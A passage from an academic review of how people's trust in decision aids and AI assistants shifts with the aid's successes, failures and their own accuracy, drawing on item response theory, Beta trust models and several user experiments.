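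The participants' bets fitted a model in which they revised their opinion of a predictor twice, once when they saw whether its prediction matched their own view of the asset and again when they saw the result, rather than just counting its correct and wrong predictions. After an algorithm's wrong prediction, they were less willing to bet on it if they had probably disagreed with it, and so would have been right themselves. The contrast effect predicts this for failures. After an algorithm's correct predictions, their own view made no detectable difference. Human predictors gained more from correct predictions that participants agreed with, which is the opposite of what the contrast effect predicts.

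Boorman and colleagues conclude that their participants' behaviour was not fully optimal. But they had not told participants that the chances were fixed. Someone who does not know this may reasonably think that some predictions are harder than others, in which case counting is not the best strategy.

### A mistake as evidence that the item was hard

A pupil who solves a problem that most of the class got wrong has shown more than one who solves a problem that everybody got right. Designers of school tests allow for this with item response models, which estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

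P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be good (ability +1) or poor (ability −1), and an item is hard (difficulty +1) or easy (difficulty −1). The table shows what a user who knows the difficulty should conclude from a single trial.

| Item | Chance that a good aid is right | Chance that a poor aid is right | Probability that the aid is good after a success | Probability that the aid is good after a failure |
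|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | .50 | .12 | .81 | .36 |
| easy | .88 | .50 | .64 | .19 |

For example, .81 is .50 / (.50 + .12). A poor aid rarely succeeds on a hard item, so a success there is strong evidence that the aid is good. A good aid rarely fails on an easy item, so a failure there is strong evidence that it is poor. Dreyfuss and Raux show that the same ordering holds for a family of models that includes the Rasch model.

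Users of an aid seldom know how hard an item is, but their own answer gives them a hint. A person of ability 0 gets 73% of easy items right and 27% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, an item this person gets wrong is hard with probability .73, and one they get right is easy with the same probability. Averaging over the two possibilities gives the following results.

| Person alone | Aid | Probability that the aid is good | Change from .50 |
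|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | .73 | +.23 |
| right | right | .66 | +.16 |
| wrong | wrong | .34 | −.16 |
| right | wrong | .27 | −.23 |

The aid's success raises trust more when the person was wrong, and its failure lowers trust more when the person was right. Both contrast hypotheses follow, even though the person in the example applies Bayes' rule correctly and never compares the aid with themselves. The doctor who missed Marina's skin cancer could reason the same way. If a trained doctor missed it, the cancer was probably hard to recognise, so the system's correct diagnosis of Marina is better evidence of skill than its diagnosis of Amy.

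The gaps are smaller than when the difficulty is known (.07 instead of .17), because a single answer is weak evidence about an item. The example shows which direction the effect should take but not how large it should be, which depends on how much the items vary and how well people know their own ability. People could therefore be right to adjust their trust in this direction but still adjust it too much.

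### Whether the aid finds the same items hard

This defence of the contrast effect requires that items hard for people are also hard for the aid. If the two difficulties are unrelated, the person's mistake is no evidence about the aid, and counting is correct again. If items hard for people are easy for the aid, the inference should reverse. In the example above, the aid's success would then raise the probability that it is good to .66 when the person was wrong and to .73 when the person was right.

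Recent comparisons of people with AI models have found all three relations. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measured a puzzle's difficulty by how long people spent on it and how much text a model generated while reasoning about it. Within a family of puzzles, such as mazes, people and models mostly agreed on which were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative (−0.51 to −0.32), because arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model.

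Results from other tasks partly follow this pattern:

- In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used 160 problems of one kind, people and models tended to fail on the same ones (a correlation of 0.67). When at least three quarters of the models failed, only 49% of people's answers were right.
- *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.38 for judgements about physical events in videos.
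- *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared accuracy across 19 categories of question and found a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy.

Users' own mistakes may therefore be a fair guide to where an aid will err if it does one narrow job, but may mislead them if it is a general assistant that does very different jobs. Even within one subject, school mathematics, Dreyfuss and Raux found that how hard a problem was for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. The version they tested in 2023 solved 82% of their problems.

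In the memory task, whether the contrast effect was an error of judgement depends on how the wrong recommendations were spread over the picture pairs. Yang and colleagues report how many wrong recommendations each group received, but not how they were placed. If the software placed them at random, a participant's own answer gave no information about the aid's ability, and the contrast effect changed trust for no good reason. The trial records could show whether the placement was random, because random errors should be about equally common after right and wrong first answers.

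Participants had no such records and knew only that the aid was an imperfect image recognition algorithm. They could reasonably expect it to have trouble with two pictures that look alike, but they had less reason to expect it to have trouble with a picture they had simply forgotten, since computers don't forget the way people do.

Participants also could not have learned from 40 trials whether the aid tended to fail on the same trials they did. Suppose a participant was right alone on 25 trials and the aid failed on 12. If the aid's failures were random, an average of 7 or 8 would fall among the 25 trials the participant got right. If the aid failed on 40% of the trials the participant got wrong and 24% of the others, which is a substantial link, 6 would fall there. Nobody could detect a difference of one or two failures while trying to remember pictures.

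So participants may have made a reasonable guess that was wrong about the actual aid. A mistaken judgement is irrational only if it was unreasonable given what the person knew.

### Whether people make this inference

A sensible person could reach the contrast effect by inference, and the best evidence that people actually do comes from Dreyfuss and Raux. When their participants learned that ChatGPT had solved a problem, they raised their estimate of its chance of solving another by about 1.6 percentage points more for every 10 points harder the first problem was for humans. When ChatGPT had failed, they lowered their estimate by about 0.8 points less for every 10 points. Because they were estimating a probability, the result can't come from a vague use of the word "trust". Difficulty also mattered more after successes than after failures, as in the memory task, but the experiment's hard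 successes were on harder problems than its hard failures, which may explain part of the difference.

How hard a task was for people was unrelated to how well ChatGPT did on it, so the participants' estimates were inaccurate. Dreyfuss and Raux still decline to call the habit a simple bias, because people who know little about an AI may have nothing better to go on than what they know about other people.

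Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report a contrary result in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. They asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Among those who received no feedback, people who thought they had done badly on a set also expected another person to have done badly, but expected the AI to have done about as well as usual. If people don't take their own trouble with a question as a sign that the AI will have trouble too, they aren't reasoning as the Rasch defence describes.

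However, participants in that experiment also thought the AI was very able. On average, they expected it to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for another person. In the Rasch model, difficulty makes little difference to a very able test-taker's expected score, because they get nearly everything right. People may therefore believe that hard questions are hard for everyone, but that the AI can still answer them. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for this explanation. Difficulty generally lowered expectations less for ChatGPT than for a random person, but it lowered them by nearly the same amount for both among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person.

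### Trust as accuracy and trust as usefulness

The bias argument also depends on the assumption that trust should follow accuracy. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether the aid will help someone achieve their goals, and an accurate aid does not always help. The slider labels in the memory task did not specify what participants were supposed to trust the aid to do, so the ratings could refer to either its accuracy or its helpfulness.

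The next table compares three aids over 100 trials. The user is right alone on 60 trials, and so is each aid.

| Aid | Both right | Only user right | Only aid right | Both wrong | Right answers if the user always follows the aid | Right answers if the user always picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right only when the user is right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| errors unrelated to the user's | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60 | 84 |
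| right whenever the user is wrong | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

The three aids are equally accurate, but the first can never improve an answer. Anthis and colleagues similarly note that a person and an AI that know the same facts may do no better together than either would alone. The user needs complementarity, which Kelly and colleagues define as the team performing better than either member. To judge whether an aid offers this, the user has to pay attention to the trials on which the aid was right and they were wrong.

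The last column is an upper limit, because it assumes that the user can tell who is right whenever the two disagree. A user who follows the aid every time gets 60 right answers with any of the three. For that user, what matters is how the aid's accuracy compares with their own, and this too can be calculated from the trials on which only one of them was right:

aid's accuracy − user's accuracy = share of trials with only the aid right − share with only the user right

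A user who gives the aid a point each time it does better than they do, and takes one away each time it does worse, is scoring it sensibly, because the score measures whether they would gain by handing over the task.

But participants can't have been rating usefulness alone. If they were, their trust should not have changed after trials on which they and the aid were both right or both wrong. In the memory task, however, trust rose when both were right and fell clearly when both were wrong. The ratings seem to depend mostly on the aid's accuracy and a little on its advantage over the user.

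Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, created another case in which the more accurate adviser was not the more useful one. Their participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. One adviser was right 80% of the time and another 60%, and both were always right when they sounded sure. When they sounded unsure, the first was right 60% of the time and the second only 20%. A participant who worked this out could do the opposite of what the second adviser suggested whenever it sounded unsure and be right 90% of the time, compared with at most 80% using the first adviser.

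The 46 participants gave higher trust ratings to accurate advisers, and also to advisers whose confidence was a good guide to whether they were right. So people's trust ratings reflect more than how often an adviser is right, even when nobody asks them to compare the adviser with themselves.

### The weaker case for outcome bias

Neither defence works as well for the effect of the final answer. A bad result is evidence of bad advice if the user cannot otherwise find out whether the advice was good. Researchers disputed this point early in the study of outcome bias. Lipshitz (1995) reports in *Judgment by Outcomes* that Hershey and Baron objected in 1992 that studies of judgement by outcomes fail to establish a bias. Lipshitz replied that the objection rests on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring a cause because its expected effect has occurred. He added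 that researchers can study such judgements without deciding whether they are biased.

However, the probabilistic form is often good reasoning. If bad advice leads to bad results more often than good advice does, a bad result should raise the probability that the advice was bad. The result stops being informative once the user knows whether the advice was right, and participants in the memory task could work that out.

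The final answer could still hint at how hard the item was, but that would not explain why trust fell further when participants gave in to the aid's wrong advice than when they resisted it. A participant who gives up a right answer for the aid's wrong one was probably unsure, which suggests that the item was hard and the aid's failure more excusable. One who keeps the right answer was probably confident, which suggests that the item was easy and the failure more damning. By this reasoning, trust should have fallen further when participants resisted.

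The contrast effect is easier to defend if users are judging how useful the aid is to them. An aid does less harm when the user can spot its errors than when its errors are convincing. Being misled is evidence that the errors are convincing, so it gives the user a relevant reason to trust the aid less. But this defence applies only when the result depends on the user's ability to recognise bad advice. Mark survived because he was anxious and well insured, and neither fact is evidence of how well the decision system will serve the next patient. Forgiving the system more in his case than in Brian's is an error on any of these accounts.

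### Experiments that could separate bias from inference

An experimenter could tell participants how hard each item is, for instance by showing the share of earlier participants who got it right. In the Rasch example, a user who knows that an item is hard should raise the probability that the aid is good to .81 after the aid gets it right, whatever their own answer was. Among items of the same stated difficulty, the contrast effect should therefore largely disappear if inference produces it, but remain if people compare the aid with themselves. Participants might also compare the aid with the displayed percentage, so a control group should see the percentage only after rating their trust.

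A second design would make the aid's errors independent of difficulty. Participants could watch the computer draw lots to decide on which trials the aid will be wrong. The experimenter should tell them that the chance of an error is the same on every trial, but not what it is, because knowing it would leave them nothing to learn about the aid's accuracy. Counting the aid's errors would then be the right way to estimate its accuracy, and any effect of participants' own answers on their estimates would be a bias. Boorman and colleagues also fixed the chance of an error, but they did not tell participants, who therefore could not know that counting was best.

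Short has used two sources of error that would suit such a study. Participants used an automated forecast to decide whether to close a school because of expected snow. The forecast went wrong because the weather was hard to predict in one experiment (208 people) and because the algorithm miscalculated in the other (163 people). Unpredictable weather makes the task hard for both people and machines, while a miscalculation can occur on any day. A single experiment could assign people at random to one of the two sources and explain it to them. If the contrast effect comes from inference, it should appear mainly with the unpredictable weather.

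The most decisive version would use an aid that does well on items people find hard and badly on items they find easy. Once participants had learned this, the contrast effect should reverse for those who reason from difficulty and stay the same for those who compare the aid with themselves. One result suggests that people can learn such a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems to either people or an AI, and showed them the result each time. People were better at the easy set (78% right, against 66% for the AI), and the AI was better at the hard set (66% against 23%). When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up giving it only the hard problems, which was the best arrangement. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% did. The experiment did not measure how participants' own answers affected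 their trust, but it shows that people assume less strongly that an AI finds the same problems hard as they do when it looks less like a person.

Instead of the single trust slider, all these designs should ask participants how many of the next ten recommendations will be right and how much they would pay to have the aid for the next ten trials. If participants' own mistakes raised only the price, they would be valuing help where they need it. If their mistakes also raised the predicted number of right recommendations, even after they had watched the computer draw lots for the errors, the contrast effect would still count as a bias.

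## How contrasts add up over repeated use

In the memory task, an aid's success raised trust by 0.7 points more on a 100-point scale when the person's own answer had been wrong. That difference is too small to notice after one trial. But a pharmacist may use the same aid thousands of times, so it matters whether such differences accumulate, cancel out or fade. Working this out requires a rule for how each new trial changes the trust left by earlier ones.

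### Two running totals

Guo and Yang proposed such a rule, designed to reproduce continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. Their model keeps two running totals for each user, α for good experiences and β for bad ones.

1. The totals start at values that express the user's attitude before the first trial.
2. After an aid success, α rises by a fixed amount, wˢ.
3. After an aid failure, β rises by a different fixed amount, wᶠ.
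4. Expected trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is α / (α + β).

The two totals also define a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how likely each trust rating is. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it narrows as the totals grow.

The table follows an invented user through three trials, with wˢ = 2 and wᶠ = 5.

| Trial | Aid's recommendation | α | β | Expected trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
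| start | – | 12 | 8 | 0.600 | – |
| 1 | correct | 14 | 8 | 0.636 | +0.036 |
| 2 | correct | 16 | 8 | 0.667 | +0.030 |
| 3 | wrong | 16 | 13 | 0.552 | −0.115 |

The second success adds less than the first because the totals are already larger. Much later, this user might have totals of 160 and 80, which also give a trust of 0.667. Another failure would then lower trust by only 0.014. The order of events does not affect the final totals, so a failure followed by two successes also leads to 16 and 13. In Lee and Moray's equation, however, recent trials count more than old ones.

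If the aid is right on a fixed share r of trials, trust eventually settles at

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

With an 80% reliable aid, the invented user's trust settles at 0.62. If successes and failures had equal weight, it would settle at 0.80, the aid's true accuracy. Giving failures extra weight therefore leaves trust permanently below the aid's accuracy.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 participants in the drone experiment. They predicted each person's remaining trust ratings from that person's ratings in the first ten trials, one further rating every ten trials, and the data of the other 38 people. The typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 14 for a third model. For most participants, the estimated weight for failures (wᶠ) was larger than the weight for successes (wˢ).

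Only the aid's successes and failures change the totals. A success adds wˢ whether the person was right or wrong alone, so the model cannot produce a contrast effect. Its good predictions don't show that the person's own answer is irrelevant, because Guo and Yang removed information about users' behaviour from the two rival models to make the comparison fair.

The person's answer could be added simply by giving each performance pattern its own weight. α would then rise by w₀₁₁ when the aid corrects a wrong answer and by w₁₁₁ when it confirms a right one. Under the contrast hypothesis for successes, w₀₁₁ is larger than w₁₁₁. β would rise by w₀₀₀, w₁₀₀ or w₁₀₁, depending on the kind of failure.

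Some later models include more than success and failure. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), trust depends on earlier trust, whether the person let the robot make the delivery, the result, and the robot's message after a failure. But the model includes no result for deliveries the person makes by hand, so it too leaves out how well the person does alone.

### Two users of the same aid

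The average adjustments that Yang and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how much contrast could matter over a session. Suppose two people use the same 80% reliable aid. Working alone, one is right on 90% of trials and the other on 50%. Each accepts the aid's advice when only the aid is right, and keeps their own answer when only they are right. The table shows how often each of the four patterns occurs if the aid's errors are unrelated to theirs.

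| Pattern | Mean adjustment | Share of trials, stronger user | Points per trial | Share of trials, weaker user | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 (both right) | +1.2 | 72% | +0.864 | 40% | +0.480 |
| 011 (aid corrects user) | +1.9 | 8% | +0.152 | 40% | +0.760 |
| 101 (user resists aid's error) | −3.7 | 18% | −0.666 | 10% | −0.370 |
| 000 (both wrong) | −4.2 | 2% | −0.084 | 10% | −0.420 |
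| All trials | | | **+0.266** | | **+0.450** |

Over 40 trials, the stronger user gains about 11 points of trust and the weaker user about 18, although the aid performed identically for both. The difference comes from the aid's successes, which more often correct the weaker user, while its failures reduce trust by almost the same amount for both. The example therefore depends on the better supported of the two contrast effects, but the size of that effect is uncertain. If the true gap between 011 and 111 is between 0.4 and 1.0 points, the users' trust gains after 40 trials differ by about 4 to 11 points.

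How users respond to bad advice can matter more. If the stronger user always gives in to it, 101 becomes 100, and the loss on each of those trials rises from 3.7 to 5.0 points. The gain per trial then falls from 0.266 to 0.032, or about 1 point in 40 trials. The weaker user would still gain about 13 points, because they have fewer right answers to give up.

These sums assume that everyone adjusts their trust by the average amount and that the adjustments do not shrink over time. The second assumption is doubtful, because the sums overstate the final gap in trust between the 90% and 70% reliable aids.

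There is also direct evidence that reactions change with experience. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, had people watch a recording of a simulated self-driving car at ten junctions and rate their trust after each. The car braked smoothly at most junctions but hard and late at some. Trust rose more slowly after a bad stop than it had at the beginning. In the version of the drive they describe in detail, the first bad stop also lowered trust much more than the second.

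The Beta model, with a weight for each pattern, allows adjustments to shrink. The weights have to be calculated from the measured adjustments, and the conversion depends on how high trust was at the time, because a success can only close part of the distance to 1 and a failure only part of the distance to 0. At a trust of 0.7, roughly the average at the end of the memory task, the success adjustments are divided by 0.3 and the failure adjustments by 0.7. The relative weights are then 4.0 for 111, 6.3 for 011, 5.3 for 101, 6.0 for 000 and 7.1 for 100.

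| User | Response to bad advice when right alone | Gain over 40 trials if adjustments stay the same | Level at which trust settles in the Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| right 90% of the time | resists | 11 | 76 |
| right 90% of the time | gives in | 1 | 71 |
| right 50% of the time | resists | 18 | 79 |
| right 50% of the time | gives in | 13 | 76 |

In this version, the two users who resist bad advice end up about 3 points apart however long they use the aid. Converting the weights at a trust of 0.6 or 0.8 changes where both users end up but leaves the gap at 2 to 3 points. A simple sum would make the gap grow without limit, reaching 18 points after 100 trials. The Beta model's result is more plausible, but the model's typical prediction error of 7 points is more than twice the gap, so its fit to existing data can't confirm that result.

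A gap in this direction may even be useful if trust should reflect how much the aid helps each user. Following the aid every time would raise the weaker user's accuracy from 50% to 80% but lower the stronger user's from 90% to 80%.

### People who do not fit the average

People also differ widely from the average adjustment. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by how well the model predicted their trust ratings and by how high those ratings were. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the aid's performance and then settled. The "disbelievers", four of whom reported almost no trust throughout, hardly reacted to anything the aid did. The "oscillators" gave ratings that kept swinging in ways the model could not predict.

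Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types in a larger sample. Their 130 participants each completed 100 trials with a threat detector that was 62 to 70% reliable. Of the participants, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from personal characteristics with about 70% accuracy, but calling every participant a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, so the overall figure doesn't show that the characteristics help.

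For a disbeliever, contrast effects can hardly add up, because trust barely moves. Oscillators are harder to interpret, because they are defined partly by the model's failure to predict them. If someone's trust depended heavily on whether they had been right themselves, a model that includes only the aid's results would predict that trust poorly. Some oscillators might therefore be people with strong contrast effects. A researcher could check by refitting the Beta model with a weight for each pattern and seeing whether any oscillators become predictable.

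Other researchers group people differently. Liu and colleagues found two groups among 138 of their participants. "Confident" people started with more trust in the car, lost it more slowly when it braked badly, and trusted it more during the recovery than "skeptical" people did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 51 people to build a model in which trust responds differently to good and bad performance, with separate parameters for each cluster of users. Grouping people this way takes less data than fitting a model to each person. None of these groupings accounts for how well people do without the machine, so they can't show whether some people compare the aid with themselves more than others do.

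### When nobody says who was right

The calculations so far assume that users find out whether the aid was right. If they don't, they have to judge it mainly by comparing its answers with their own. The trainee teachers, for example, trusted the AI less when it disagreed with them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how much feedback matters with a conversational assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. After each conversation, participants answered the question again.

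The clearest test is their third experiment, which randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many of the 203 participants who had conversations gave up their right answer for the assistant's wrong one.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
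|---|---|---|
| always right | 67% | 38% |
| always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the unhelpful assistant's apparent advantage could easily be chance (p = .35). The first two experiments showed the same pattern on questions that participants were unsure about. After feedback, 95% followed an assistant that had always been right, 80% one that had been right half the time and 61% one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

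After four correct answers in a row, people had good reason to rely on the assistant, so 67% of them gave up something they knew when the assistant contradicted it. Users can learn from feedback how reliable an aid has usually been, but not when it is about to be wrong.

The first four conversations could have produced a contrast effect. The helpful assistant agreed with two right answers and corrected two wrong ones, while the unhelpful assistant endorsed two wrong answers and disputed two right ones. Jones and colleagues chose answers participants were confident in, partly because they expected an assistant to make a particular impression when it was right and the person was confidently wrong. But everyone with the same kind of assistant saw the same mix of agreement and disagreement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contrast from that of the assistant's accuracy.

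The mixture may also explain why people learned so little without feedback. Each assistant agreed with the participant exactly twice, so participants could not use agreement to judge which one was better. Outside the laboratory, a knowledgeable user would agree more often with a good assistant than with a bad one. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback.

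Their results also suggest that reliance on these assistants starts high and has more room to fall than to rise. In a fourth experiment, where all participants received feedback, 83% adopted the assistant's answer the first time it disagreed with them. This share was 90% after the assistant had given four correct answers, which was not a significant rise, and 55% after it had given two correct and two wrong. A follow-up comparison with a fairer starting point did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. If people begin by trusting an assistant this much, their trust has little room to grow when it corrects them, and their reactions to its failures will matter more.

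### Aids that respond to the user's trust

A designer who could observe a user's trust might try to correct it as it drifts. *Adjust for Trust* tested this idea with members of the public who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed written cases. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

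Trust predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. When people disagreed with the AI, they tended to switch to its answer more often at higher trust ratings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are between group averages, so a single person's rating is a weaker guide to that person's next choice.

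The researchers then changed the AI's behaviour according to the last rating. If trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation that supported its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. The results below come from problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed and trust was in the relevant range.

| What the AI did | Main effect on reliance | Improvement in final accuracy |
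|---|---|---|
| supporting explanation at low trust | people rejected 13–31% less good advice | 10–19% |
| counter-explanation at high trust | people accepted 10–23% less bad advice | 8–20% |

Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced reliance on bad advice, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help at low trust. In another test, with a real language model, 60 people answered science questions, half of them with both kinds of explanation. When trust was very low or very high, those who got explanations were 67.8% accurate, compared with 58.4% for the others. However, the explanations may have changed who had low or high trust later, so these comparisons don't involve strictly equivalent groups.

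Nobody has shown that such an aid can correct contrast effects. *Adjust for Trust* did not test whether people's own answers affected their trust adjustments, or whether the explanations changed any such effect. Its thresholds also seem too coarse to correct contrast effects. After 40 trials, the two users in the earlier example differ by 7 points out of 100, which is less than one point on its scale. An explanation would appear for one and not the other only if a threshold fell between them.

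A fixed threshold also treats all users alike, when it should vary with how accurate they are alone. A trust level of 9 in an 80% reliable aid is risky for someone who is right 90% of the time alone, but does little harm to someone who is right half the time. The researchers recognise this and suggest that future systems consider the AI's accuracy relative to the user's. Such a system would need to measure how well the user does alone, which it could do by asking for an answer before giving advice.

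It would also need an estimate of how much the user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust without asking users. The AI's accuracy minus the user's, over all problems so far, had a correlation of only 0.25 with reported trust. The correlation was 0.35 for the AI's accuracy over the last five problems and 0.43 for a running score that gave recent results more weight. This suggests that trust depends more on the aid's own record than on its lead over the user, as in the memory task, but the comparison is not a fair test of contrast because only the two better measures favoured recent results. None of the methods detected moments of low or high trust well, and all of them used feedback on who had been right, which many users of conversational assistants never receive.
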